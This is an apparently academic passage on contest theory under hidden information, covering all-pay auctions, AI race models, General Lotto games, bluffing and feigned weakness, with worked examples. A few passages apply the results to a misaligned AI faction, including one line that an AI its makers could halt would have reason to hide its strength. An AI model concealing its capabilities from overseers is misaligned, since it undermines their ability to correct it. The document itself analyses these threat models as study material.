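### Does uncertainty help the underdog?

The lottery contests above give mixed support to the common claim that uncertainty encourages underdogs. The argument is that a weak side may give up if it can see it is outmatched, so hiding the favourite's strength should keep it fighting. An all-pay auction with two private values is a harder test of this claim.

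Suppose each side has a unit cost of 1 and a value for the prize drawn independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. The favourite is the side with the higher value, H, and the underdog is the side with the lower value, L.

If both values are public, both sides must randomise their effort. The favourite picks its effort uniformly at random between 0 and L, since the underdog would never exert more than L. The underdog exerts nothing with probability 1 − L/H and otherwise picks uniformly from the same range. The favourite's average effort is therefore L/2 and the underdog's is L²/(2H), and the underdog wins with probability L/(2H).

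If values are private, a side's rival can't predict its effort even when it follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't need to randomize. Suppose both sides follow a rule b that sets effort by value. A side with value v that acted as if its value were z would win with probability z and earn vz − b(z) on average. Acting on its true value is best only if b′(v) = v, which gives b(v) = v²/2.

Averaging over all pairs of values gives these results:

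| | Values public | Values private |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite's average effort | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Underdog's average effort | 1/9 | 1/12 |
| Total effort | 5/18 | 1/3 |
| Underdog's chance of exerting no effort | 1/2 | 0 |
| Underdog's chance of winning | 1/4 | 0 |

The underdog now always takes part but loses, because both sides follow the same rule, under which the side with the higher value always exerts more effort.

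This happens for two reasons. First, the favourite can no longer see that its rival is weak, so it can't safely reduce its effort. With values of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, its average effort is 0.15 if the values are public and 0.405 if they are private. Second, the favourite no longer has a reason to randomise its effort, so the underdog can't win by facing a randomly low effort, which is how it won a quarter of the time when values were public.

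Averaged over all the rivals it might meet, a side with a value below about 0.61 exerts less effort when values are private than when they are known, and a side with a higher value exerts more. So the popular claim is right about taking part but wrong about effort and winning, at least in this contest. The result that the lower-value side always loses depends on both values coming from the same distribution. If the distributions differed, the two sides would follow different rules, and the side with the higher value could sometimes lose.

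Neither side gains or loses on average from this mutual secrecy. A side that values the prize at v earns an average of v²/2 with or without it. When values are private, the side that values the prize more always wins, which raises the prize's average value to its winner by 1/18, but the extra effort uses up exactly that gain.

Total effort rises here, and Wasser cites work by Morath and Münster showing that average effort in all-pay auctions is in general higher with private than with public information. This does not hold in general for lottery contests. Whether secrecy will calm a conflict therefore depends a good deal on how much luck is involved.

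### An unknown number of rivals

A side may also not know how many rivals it faces. Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, compared a contest with an uncertain number of participants to one whose known number of participants equals the expected number in the first. Total effort is lower under uncertainty, as long as somebody is sure to take part.

Suppose a lottery contest is equally likely to have two or four equal participants, all with a unit cost of 1. A participant in the contest should think four more likely than two, because a contest of four has more places. If participants are drawn at random from a pool of four, it should put the odds at 2 to 1 in favor of four. Each participant would exert an effort of 0.25 in a contest known to have two participants and 0.1875 in one known to have four. Weighting these by the odds gives an effort of 0.208. The expected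 number of participants is three, so the expected total effort is 0.625, compared with 0.667 if there were known to be three.

The shortfall arises because each additional rival adds less to total effort than the one before. With n known participants, the total is 1 − 1/n, so average total effort is lower when n is uncertain than when it is known to equal its mean. Effort is also poorly matched to the actual number of participants. Two participants together exert 0.417 instead of the 0.5 they would if they knew there were only two of them, and four exert 0.833 instead of 0.75.

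Kahana and Klunover, in *A note on Poisson contests*, found the same fall in effort when the number of contestants follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of at least two. This is only loosely relevant to AI systems whose copies might act together or separately, because in both papers everyone shares the uncertainty, while a set of copies might well know how many independent parties it contains.

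### AI races and the danger of knowing too much

In the contests described so far, only the side that makes an effort bears the burden of it. In a race to build a dangerous technology, a side can also get ahead by cutting corners on safety, which may harm everybody.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level; otherwise the AI causes a disaster, and every team gets 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

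They compared three cases: teams that know nobody's capability, including their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 3, their formulas give disaster risks of 0, 4/27 (about 15%) and 8/27 (about 30%) respectively, so the risk rises as the teams know more.

The last two cases differ in which teams take risks. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, teams cut corners whenever they are close in capability, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ.

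Even in this model, making capabilities public doesn't always increase the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 56% with private capabilities and 42% with public ones. In some of those races the leader is far enough ahead that it can be careful and still win, and it knows this when capabilities are public.

A stronger objection is that the best performer wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a rule that leaves room for luck. If two states have performances k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

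e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows it approaches the earlier model.

With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they found that public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones if m is above about 6 and safer if it is below. When capabilities are public, two well-matched rivals cut corners if a tiny lead could decide the race. They quickly become more careful as luck matters more, because a tiny lead is then worth little. Safety doesn't improve as much when capabilities are private, because a state that fears it is behind still has reason to gamble. At every level of decisiveness, states were at least as safe knowing nobody's capability as knowing only their own.

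The existence of the reversal is more impressive than its size. For the same values of μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% when the lead is fully decisive, whether capabilities are public or private. The risk doubled in the earlier example because μ was larger. So the case for secrecy in a decisive race also depends on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, which nobody has measured for AI.

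Neither model fits a race that includes a misaligned AI faction, because every competitor in them loses from a disaster, whereas an outcome that humans would call a disaster might be a victory for the faction. In both models, the two sides' capabilities are also either both hidden or both visible, so neither covers the case in which only one side's are visible. The models are more useful for studying the race between AI developers, in which a disaster could create such a faction.

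Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, capabilities were hidden and the United States thought it was behind. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By the time the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had built 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

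The missile case fits the model's mechanism less well than the paper suggests. In the model, states are uncertain about each other but right on average, whereas the Air Force was wrong by a factor of perhaps a hundred. Such an error can drive a race whatever the success function.

Their evidence on decisiveness comes from the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American programme was growing fast and taking more risks. The model predicts both as a lead becomes more decisive, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised the stakes on its own.

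## Hidden budgets spread over many fronts

An airport has a fixed number of security staff and several terminals to protect. This is a fixed-budget contest, so the airport decides only where to put the staff.

The usual model for such contests is the General Lotto game. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which two sides divide their budgets among a set of fronts, and the larger force on each front wins that front's whole value. Each side draws its forces at random, and its budget limits only the average total, so one draw can exceed the budget if others fall below it. The older Colonel Blotto game requires every draw to stay within the budget, but it is much harder to solve.

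To keep the numbers simple, suppose that all fronts are equally valuable and that a budget of 1 means an average force of 1 per front. (If some fronts are worth more, both sides send more to them in proportion, and the overall result is the same.) If one side has a budget of A and the other has B, the first side's share of the total value is

- A / (2B) if A is no larger than B
- 1 − B / (2A) if A is larger

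Equal budgets therefore give each side half of the value, and a side with twice its rival's budget gets 75%.

Suppose the stronger side has an average of B units of force per front and the weaker side has A. The stronger side draws its force on each front uniformly at random from between 0 and 2B, so a rival that sends x units to a front, up to 2B, wins it with probability x/(2B). Each unit adds the same chance of winning wherever it goes, so the weaker side can expect to win a fraction A/(2B) of the fronts however it divides its budget, as long as it never sends more than 2B to one front. In equilibrium, it contests a fraction A/B of the fronts, with forces drawn from the same range, and leaves the rest empty.

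The loose budget limit matters less when there are many fronts. If the stronger side draws each force independently, its total typically misses its budget by about 6% with 100 fronts and about 29% with four. The model therefore suits a struggle over thousands of computers better than one over a handful of data centres.

These percentages, like the other worked figures in this section, are original calculations unless a source is named.

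### When a hidden budget makes no difference

In *Incomplete and Asymmetric Information in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues solved the case in which one side's budget is public and the other's, which is either high or low, is hidden.

If even the high budget is no larger than the public one, secrecy changes nothing. The visible side is then at least as strong as either type, so its best plan is to draw its forces uniformly at random from 0 to 2B, where B is its own budget. It would do the same if it knew its rival's type. The equilibrium strategies in an earlier version of the paper, *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021), have this form. A type with budget A gets its usual share, A/(2B). Because this share is linear in A, the hidden side's average share is the same as if it always held its average budget.

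A side with enough resources therefore doesn't need to estimate its rival's budget accurately. It only needs to be sure that the rival's budget is no larger than its own. If the model applied to an aligned side facing a misaligned AI faction with an unknown amount of compute, a reliable upper limit on that compute would be enough.

But the visible side's plan does depend on its rival's budget if the rival is stronger. Against a known budget A that is larger than its own budget B, the visible side abandons a fraction 1 − B/A of the fronts and contests the others with forces between 0 and 2A. If the rival's budget could be larger or smaller than its own, it has to choose a plan without knowing whether to abandon any fronts.

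### When secrecy pays

Call the hidden side's high budget H, its low budget L and the probability of the high one p. Its average budget is then M = pH + (1 − p)L. Paarporn and colleagues found five kinds of equilibrium:

- If M is no larger than B and H isn't too far above B, given L, the hidden side gets M/(2B), as if it always held its average budget. This includes every case in which H is no larger than B.
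- If M is larger than B and the two possible budgets are fairly close together, the hidden side gets 1 − B/(2M), which is again what it would get by always holding the average.
- If H is far above B and L is at least B but well below H, the strong type wins every front. The weak type gets what it would if its budget were known.
- If H is far above B and L is below B but not too small, the same thing happens, except that the weak type's share is now L/(2B).
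- In the remaining cases, the gap between H and L is wide but H isn't high enough for the visible side to give up on fighting the strong type. The hidden side's share lies between what it would get if its budget were known and what it would get by always holding the average.

In that last case, the formula for the hidden side's share can be written as

k√M − k²B/2, where k = (√M + √((1 − p)L)) / H

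Suppose the public budget is 1, and the hidden budget is 2 with probability 1/4 and 0.2 otherwise. The average hidden budget is 0.65, which makes k about 0.597 and the hidden side's share 30.3%.

The visible side draws a force between 0 and 1.30 for 74% of the fronts and between 1.30 and 2.70 for the other 26%. The strong type sends between 1.30 and 2.70 to every front, so it wins all of the lightly defended fronts and half of the others, or 87% of them. The weak type sends nothing to 69% of the fronts and between 0 and 1.30 to the rest, and wins about 11% of all fronts. Weighting these shares by the probabilities of the two types, 1/4 for strong and 3/4 for weak, gives the hidden side's average of 30.3%.

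If the visible side knew its rival's type, the strong type would get 75% of the total value and the weak type 10%, for an average of 26.3%. Secrecy therefore gains the hidden side about 4 percentage points. The visible side loses the same amount, so it shouldn't give up more than about 4% of the total value for scouting that would reveal its rival's type.

The hidden side would get 32.5% if its budget were always 0.65, and secrecy can never give it more than that. A side with a constant budget of 0.65 could imitate the hidden side by acting like the strong type a quarter of the time and like the weak type otherwise, and its spending would still average 0.65. The hidden side can't shift its spending this way, because it can't save part of a high budget for the times when its budget is low. In this example, secrecy recovers about two thirds of what the hidden side loses because its budget varies.

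The table shows what happens when the high budget changes while the public budget stays at 1, the low budget at 0.2, and the probability of the high budget at 1/4.

| Hidden side's high budget | Its average share, type public | Its average share, type hidden | Its share with a steady average budget | Strong type's share, public → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 50% → 50% |
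| 1.5 | 24.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 67% → 75% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 30.3% | 32.5% | 75% → 87% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 32.3% | 45.0% | 83% → 97% |
| 6 | 30.4% | 32.5% | 69.7% | 92% → 100% |

Secrecy helps most when the strong type is two or three times as strong as the visible side. A much stronger type would win nearly everything even if its strength were known, so it has less to gain from hiding.

Once the high budget reaches about 3.67, the visible side competes only with the weak type, a feature of this kind of equilibrium that Paarporn and Brown (2022) point out in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*. With a high budget of 6, for example, the visible side never sends more than 2 to a front, while the strong type always sends at least 2. Even if it knew it faced the strong type, the visible side would win only 8% of the fronts, so it gives up little by preparing for the weak type.

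Planning only for the weak type is sensible if the visible side cares about its average share of the fronts. By that measure, a 25% chance of losing every front is no worse than losing a quarter of them for certain. But if the visible side could recover from losing some fronts but not all of them, the gamble is much worse, and planning only for the weak type could be a serious mistake.

### Why neither type loses from secrecy

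In these contests, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so hiding a budget never hurts the side that hides it, whatever the budget's size, and never helps the visible side. If the visible side knew its rival's budget, it would choose the plan that left that rival with the least. Any other plan leaves the rival with at least as much. In the lottery contests with hidden ability, by contrast, secrecy usually helped one type and hurt the other, and the visible side sometimes earned more by not knowing its rival's strength.

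For the same reason, information about the rival's budget can't hurt the visible side. In an example from Paarporn and colleagues, the hidden budget is equally likely to be 5 or 1, and knowing which it is raises the visible side's payoff by up to 23%. The information helps most when the visible side's own budget is between 1 and 5, and doesn't help at all once that budget reaches 5.

These results assume that effort has no cost. The visible side therefore always spends its whole budget, so uncertainty can't make it spend too little, as it did in the lottery contests, and can't save it money either. Paarporn and Brown show that if the visible side can choose how much to invest, the hidden side may also benefit from signalling its budget.

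### Supplying forces at random

A side can also make its budget uncertain on purpose. Paarporn and colleagues consider a commander who supplies two subordinates, each fighting a separate opponent. The commander can give each subordinate a definite budget or draw the budgets at random. The opponents know the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

If the commander and the opponents have fixed stocks of resources that cost nothing to use, random budgets bring no benefit because, as explained above, a subordinate with a hidden, varying budget can't do better than one who always has the average. But if both sides pay for their resources and the opponents decide how much to buy after learning the probabilities, randomising can improve the commander's outcome by a factor of up to four.

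For example, suppose the commander faces a single opponent over fronts worth 128 in total, and each unit of force costs the commander 4 and the opponent 1. The commander's best definite budget is 1 unit. The opponent responds by buying 8 units, which leaves the commander with a sixteenth of the total value, or 8. Subtracting the 4 spent on the unit leaves the commander a net gain of 4.

Now suppose the commander supplies 16 units with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The opponent can spend next to nothing and still win every front whenever the commander supplies nothing, which is worth 96 on average. Buying more would also win the opponent some fronts when the 16 units appear, but the extra cost would cancel the gain. (A budget slightly above 16 would make the opponent strictly prefer to spend next to nothing.) The commander therefore wins every front a quarter of the time, which is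 worth 32 on average. The forces cost 16 on average, so the commander ends up 16 ahead instead of 4.

The opponent is behaving sensibly and knows the true probabilities, but it still loses everything whenever the large force appears. A defender whose safeguards all use resources could be in the same position, because preparing for a threat that is usually absent may use more resources than it protects. As with unlikely but dangerous rivals in the lottery contest, this conclusion would change if the defender had undervalued what it could lose.

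The commander also has to stick to the announced probabilities. Once the opponent has bought almost nothing, the commander could win the fronts it was supposed to leave empty by sending even a token force. An opponent who expected this would buy more, and the advantage would shrink. The fourfold figure therefore applies to a commander who can make a binding commitment, which may be difficult for a faction trying to hide its existence.

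### Private budgets on both sides

Players may not need to randomise when both sides' budgets are private. *A Blotto game with Incomplete Information* (Adamo and Matros, 2009) studies a contest in which each player's budget is drawn from the same known distribution and cannot be exceeded. If that distribution meets a certain condition, there is an equilibrium in which every player divides its budget among the prizes in proportion to their values. For example, a player with a budget of 0.8, facing one prize worth three quarters of the total and another worth a quarter, would send 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second.

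Since everyone follows the same rule, the player with the largest budget wins every prize. Suppose two players have budgets of 0.6 and 0.5, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The player with 0.6 wins all the prizes, whereas in the General Lotto game with public budgets it would win about 58% of them. This resembles the all-pay auction with private values, where the sides also had no need to randomise and the one that valued the prize more always won.

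The condition is that each extra unit of budget raises a player's chance of having the largest budget by no more than the previous unit did. Otherwise a player can do better by abandoning some prizes and concentrating on the others. The condition is harder to meet with more rivals. In one of Adamo and Matros's examples it holds with two players but fails with three, and they note that for any distribution of budgets it fails once there are enough players.

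### Fronts decided partly by luck

In all these games, the larger force on a front wins it for certain. If each front is instead a lottery contest, hiding a budget has no effect, provided both sides value the fronts alike and have no other use for their resources.

In that case, extra force on a front has diminishing returns, so a side facing an evenly spread rival does best to spread its own forces evenly too. This is true whatever the rival's budget, so the visible side would make the same choice whether or not it knew that budget, even if its rival might be much stronger.

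With the budgets from the main example, the strong type would get 2/3 of the value and the weak type 1/6. The hidden side's average share would be 29.2%, with or without secrecy. It gained 4 percentage points from secrecy in the General Lotto game only because small differences in force decided each front.

*An asymmetric lottery Blotto game with a possible budget surplus and incomplete information* (Kim and Kim, 2017) analyses a lottery version in which sides may have resources left over and don't know their opponents' budgets. If leftover resources are worth something, the visible side has to decide how much to spend as well as where. The best amount can depend on its rival's budget, so secrecy can matter again even when luck helps decide each front.

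## Showing strength, hiding it and bluffing

A model with fixed secrecy leaves out the question of when a side with hidden strength wants its rival to know about it. *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2018) introduces this question with the example of a mystery swimmer who enters a race against the best high school swimmers and can leak his name to the press beforehand. If he is Michael Phelps, he should leak it, because the others will see that they have little chance and won't train as hard. If he is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion well past his prime, he should keep quiet, because his name would make them train harder.

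The worked figures in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

### A costly display before the contest

Their model adds one step to the lottery contest in which only one side's ability is hidden. That side is a newcomer, and the other is an incumbent. Before the contest, the newcomer can put on a display of any size. The display doesn't help it win, and each unit is as hard for it to produce as a unit of effort, so the same display is easier for an able newcomer than for a weak one. The incumbent sees the display and revises its beliefs about the newcomer's ability, and then both sides choose their efforts.

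Denter and colleagues assume that the newcomer's highest possible unit cost is at most twice its lowest, and that the incumbent's unit cost lies within that range, so even the weakest possible newcomer competes. Most of their results still hold if the highest cost is up to four times the lowest, but the model doesn't cover a rival that might be either harmless or ten times as able as the incumbent.

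Whatever its own type, a newcomer wants the incumbent to make as little effort as possible. It therefore wants to pass for whichever type the incumbent would fight least. Suppose the newcomer's unit cost is either c_L (strong) or c_H (weak), and the incumbent's is c_I. Against a type it knows to have unit cost c, the incumbent exerts c / (c_I + c)². This is the same for both types when c_I² = c_L · c_H. The strong type displays its strength only if

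c_I ≥ √(c_L · c_H)

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the newcomer's two possible costs. If the incumbent's cost is above this mean, the incumbent is weak enough that a strong newcomer would discourage it, so both types of newcomer want to look strong. If the incumbent's cost is below the mean, both types want to look weak. This condition doesn't depend on how likely each type is.

For example, suppose the incumbent's unit cost is 1 and the newcomer's is equally likely to be 1/4 (strong) or 1 (weak). The geometric mean of the newcomer's two possible costs is 1/2, which is below the incumbent's cost, so the strong type should display its strength. The incumbent exerts 0.16 units of effort against a newcomer it believes to be strong and 0.25 against one it believes to be weak. A weak newcomer that passed for strong would raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.36. A display of 0.11 units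 is just enough to cancel that gain, so the weak type has no reason to copy it. The display lowers the strong type's payoff by only 0.0275, because its unit cost is a quarter of the weak type's, while passing for weak would lower it by 0.0775.

| | Nobody displays | Strong type displays |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's effort against the strong type | 0.213 | 0.160 |
| Incumbent's effort against the weak type | 0.213 | 0.250 |
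| Strong newcomer's payoff | 0.592 | 0.613 |
| Weak newcomer's payoff | 0.290 | 0.250 |
| Incumbent's average payoff | 0.133 | 0.145 |

The display helps both the strong newcomer and the incumbent, which no longer wastes effort on a contest it will probably lose. The weak newcomer is worse off, because its failure to display reveals its weakness, and in this example it loses more than the strong newcomer gains. A newcomer that didn't yet know its own type would expect a payoff of 0.431 if displays were possible and 0.441 if they weren't, so it would prefer them to be impossible.

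Denter and colleagues also find that displays reduce total effort in the contest and make the stronger side more likely to win. Here total effort, not counting the display, falls from 0.69 to 0.65, and the strong newcomer's chance of winning rises from 77% to 80%.

### Why being better is not enough

The condition for a display can also be written as c_L ≤ c_I² / c_H. If the incumbent's unit cost (c_I) is 1 and the weak type's (c_H) is 1.25, the strong type's (c_L) must be 0.8 or less. A newcomer with a unit cost of 0.9 is stronger than the incumbent but should still hide its strength, because the incumbent would work harder against such a close rival than against the weak type.

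When newcomers' costs can take any value in a range, those whose cost is below some threshold display their strength and the rest stay quiet. Denter and colleagues show that this threshold is always below the incumbent's cost, unless the incumbent is as weak as the weakest possible newcomer. Suppose newcomers' costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. If the incumbent's cost is 1.5, only newcomers with costs below about 1.28 display their strength, although half of all newcomers are stronger than the incumbent. If the incumbent's cost is below about 1.28, no newcomer does.

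Weak newcomers have the opposite problem. Suppose the incumbent's unit cost is still 1 but the newcomer's is 1 or 4. The incumbent would exert only 0.16 units of effort against a newcomer it knew to be weak, so the weak type would like to prove its weakness. But it would make at most 0.01 units of display to avoid being mistaken for the strong type, whereas the strong type would make up to 0.11 units to be mistaken for the weak one. The strong type would copy any display the weak type was willing to make, so neither type makes one.

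With two types, these results hold even if the display isn't pure waste, as long as each unit of display adds no more than two thirds of a unit of effort to the contest. Above that level, a strong newcomer has a second reason to display, because displaying lets it commit to a high effort before the incumbent moves.

The model assumes that the incumbent can't keep the newcomer out of the contest. If an AI system's makers could halt it after seeing what it can do, it would have a further reason to hide its strength.

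### Why a strong incumbent prefers not to know

Denter and colleagues found that the incumbent wants to learn the newcomer's type exactly when the strong type wants to reveal it. With many types, newcomers choose the same threshold that the incumbent would have picked for them. Each side wants to win, but both gain when they fight less.

A strong incumbent prefers not to know its rival's strength because ignorance has a similar effect to commitment. Dixit showed that a favourite would like to commit to more effort than it exerts in a simultaneous contest, because that discourages its rival. It can't do so credibly if everyone knows that the rival is weak. If it doesn't know the rival's strength, the possibility of a stronger rival keeps its effort up.

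In the example where the newcomer's cost is 1 or 4, the incumbent would ideally commit to an effort of 0.25 against the weak type, which is just enough to drive it out. An incumbent that knows it faces the weak type exerts only 0.16, while one that doesn't know the newcomer's type exerts 0.184. Not knowing therefore raises the incumbent's payoff against the weak type from 0.640 to 0.673, and lowers its payoff against an equally strong newcomer only from 0.250 to 0.245.

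For a weak incumbent, by contrast, not knowing the newcomer's type moves its effort further from the ideal against either type. Suppose the newcomer's cost of effort is either 1/4 (strong) or 1 (weak). The incumbent would ideally commit to an effort of 0.0625 against the strong type and 0.25 against the weak one. If it knows the type, it exerts 0.16 against the strong type and 0.25 against the weak one. If it doesn't, it exerts 0.213 against both.

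As before, ignorance can raise the incumbent's payoff but not its chance of winning. An incumbent that cared mainly about not losing would therefore want the information even when it was strong.

### Proof, silence and lies

A display of strength works because a weak newcomer would have to sacrifice a lot to copy it. A side may also be able to prove whether it is strong or weak without sacrificing anything, or it may simply claim to be one or the other.

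Epstein and Mealem add a stage to their model in which the hidden side can declare its type before the contest. Suppose it can stay silent but can't lie, and its weaker type gains from being known. The weaker type then declares itself. The stronger type would rather stay hidden, but its silence identifies it, so the other side knows which type it faces in either case.

The same reasoning works with more types, one step at a time, in a process economists call unravelling. Let the visible side's unit cost be 1 and the hidden side's be 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. If every type stays silent, the visible side exerts effort of 0.195. The type with a cost of 4 would face only 0.160 if it proved its weakness, so it does. A silent rival must then have a cost of 1 or 2, and the visible side raises its effort against it to 0.233. The type with a cost of 2 would face 0.222 if it proved its cost,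 so it does too. Only the strongest type stays silent, so its silence reveals its strength.

Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, proved a general version for contests in which luck plays a part. If both sides have secrets but one is clearly the favourite, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome. The underdog's weakest type reveals itself to calm the favourite, and the favourite's strongest type reveals itself to discourage the underdog. The result holds even without a clear favourite if only one side has a secret, but it can fail if both sides have secrets and are too similar in strength.

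If the hidden side can lie, its claims about its strength carry no information. In Epstein and Mealem's case, a strong hidden side would also claim to be weak, because the visible side would put in less effort if it believed the claim. They prove that no equilibrium exists in which such claims reveal the hidden side's strength. Ewerhart and Lareida show that both sides will ignore unverifiable claims even when a trustworthy mediator passes them on.

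The amount of unravelling in practice therefore depends on what a side can prove, and strength is usually easier to prove than weakness. A chess player can show that she is strong by winning games, but losing them doesn't show that she is weak, because she may have lost on purpose. Suppose the hidden side is either strong or weak, and only strength can be proved. If the visible side is weak, a strong hidden side reveals its strength, so silence identifies a weak one. If the visible side is strong, a strong hidden side keeps quiet and a weak one can't prove its weakness, so silence doesn't distinguish them. Costly displays follow the same pattern. A strong visible side shouldn't infer from a rival's silence that the rival is weak.

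Unravelling can also hurt both sides. In the earlier example of a hidden underdog with a unit cost of 2 or 8, both sides earned more on average with secrecy than without it. If the hidden side can prove its type for free, the weaker type does so for a small gain and exposes the stronger type, which loses far more. Before learning its type, the hidden side would therefore prefer to commit to silence.

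### Committing in advance to share information

Companies do sometimes commit in advance to sharing information, for example by joining an industry association that pools its members' data. *Information Sharing in Contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2015) studies such commitments in an all-pay auction between two firms. Each firm decides whether to share before it learns its own information, and a firm that shares must provide hard evidence.

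They first consider firms that value the prize differently. If each firm's value is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, its average profit is as follows:

| | Rival shares | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Firm stays silent | 0.227 | 0.167 |

Each firm does better by staying silent about its value, whatever the other does, and Kovenock and colleagues prove that this holds for other distributions of values too. Even the strongest firm, which values the prize at 1, earns 0.5 if neither firm shares its value but only 0.37 if it alone does. The larger effort always wins, so a rival that knows a firm's value can adjust its own effort to that value.

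The firms could still agree to share only if both do. When both share, average profits stay the same and effort falls, as in the earlier all-pay auction with private values. An outsider who benefits from the firms' effort, such as a government buying research, might therefore want to ban the agreement.

If the prize is worth the same to both firms and each has some information about its value, even an agreement to share that information leaves both worse off. Once both know the value, competing for the prize uses up its full value and neither firm makes a profit. Suppose the value is the sum of two numbers, each drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and each firm knows one of them. A firm earns 0.167 on average if it keeps its number secret, whatever the other firm does, and nothing if it shares the number.

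In a lottery contest, some players gain by proving their type, but *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types* (Serena 2021) notes that players in an all-pay auction have no incentive to disclose theirs. Kovenock and colleagues show that staying silent is still an equilibrium in the all-pay auction when firms decide whether to disclose after learning their information. In a second equilibrium every firm discloses, but only because each expects its rival to respond aggressively to silence, and even then no firm gains by disclosing. Unravelling therefore seems much less likely in a contest where small differences in effort decide the result.

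### Bluffing about a budget

In the General Lotto game, hiding a budget never hurt the side that hid it, because the other side always spent everything it had. That changes if the visible side first decides how much force to buy. Paarporn and Brown studied a case in which the hidden side sends a message about its budget before that decision. The hidden side always sends the message "high" when its budget is high, and sometimes sends it when its budget is low.

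Suppose the fronts are worth 1 in total, the hidden budget is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and each unit of force costs the visible side 0.3. Against an average budget of M, the visible side's first unit of force wins 1/(2M) of the total value. With no message, M is 1.5 and the first unit wins 0.333, more than it costs, so the visible side buys about 1.58 units. The hidden side gets 47% of the value.

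If a low-budget side bluffs half the time, two thirds of the "high" messages are true. On receiving one, the visible side expects an average budget of 5/3, so its first unit would win exactly 0.3. It has nothing to gain by competing and stays out. (A slightly lower rate of bluffing would make it strictly prefer to.)

| How often a low-budget side claims a high budget | Hidden side's average share |
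|---|---|
| Always (the same as sending no message) | 47% |
| Never | 69% |
| Half the time | 85% |

Here the hidden side does better with complete honesty than with silence, and better still with partial honesty, because some of its bluffs work as long as true messages are common enough. If it bluffed 51% of the time when its budget was low, the visible side would start buying force again and the hidden side's share would drop back to 47%. Paarporn and Brown find that the best policy can almost double the hidden side's payoff when a high budget is very likely and the price of force is just high enough that the visible side would be deterred if it knew the budget was high.

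In this example, the visible side's share of the fronts falls from 53% to 15%, but it also spends far less, so its average net payoff rises slightly, from 0.051 to 0.056.

The important assumption is that the hidden side chooses its rate of bluffing before it learns its budget, then announces that rate and sticks to it. Without that commitment, a side with a low budget would always claim a high one, because deterring the visible side gives it everything instead of 39%. The visible side would expect this and ignore the message. The hidden side might commit by letting an outside inspector publish the result of a test with a known error rate, but a faction that nobody is supposed to know about could hardly do that. Paarporn and Brown also assume that a side with a high budget never pretends to have a low one, reasoning that no competitor would want to look weaker than it is.

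### Feigned weakness in war

Sometimes a competitor wants to look weaker than it is. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) starts from a strong state's conflicting aims. To win concessions, the state needs its opponent to know that it is strong. But if war breaks out anyway, it will do better against an opponent that has prepared for a weak enemy.

In Slantchev's model, one state (the challenger) makes a demand, and another (the defender) can accept it or fight. Before fighting, the defender can mobilise extra forces at a cost, which is worthwhile only against a strong challenger. Suppose mobilising costs 20% of the prize and cuts a weak challenger's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, and a strong challenger's from 70% to 40%. The defender should then mobilise only if it thinks the challenger is at least as likely to be strong as weak. If war comes, a strong challenger that seemed weak enough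 to keep the defender from mobilising has a 70% chance of winning instead of 40%.

A large demand would reveal a strong state's hidden strength. Slantchev shows that such a state will therefore sometimes make the modest demand that a weak one would make, accepting a worse settlement to keep the advantage of surprise if the demand fails. The absence of a threatening signal is therefore not clear evidence of weakness.

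Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. At the end of September 1950, the United States had to decide whether to send forces north of the 38th parallel, which divided the two Koreas. It judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible, partly because it saw no sign of the preparations a serious war would need. China had made threats, but mostly through its own media and a diplomatic channel the Americans distrusted.

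In late November, the American command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. On November 24, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive meant to bring the troops home by Christmas. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They had marched over mountain roads and hidden themselves, their animals and their equipment during the day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man had to stay still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't. The Chinese counterattack defeated the offensive.

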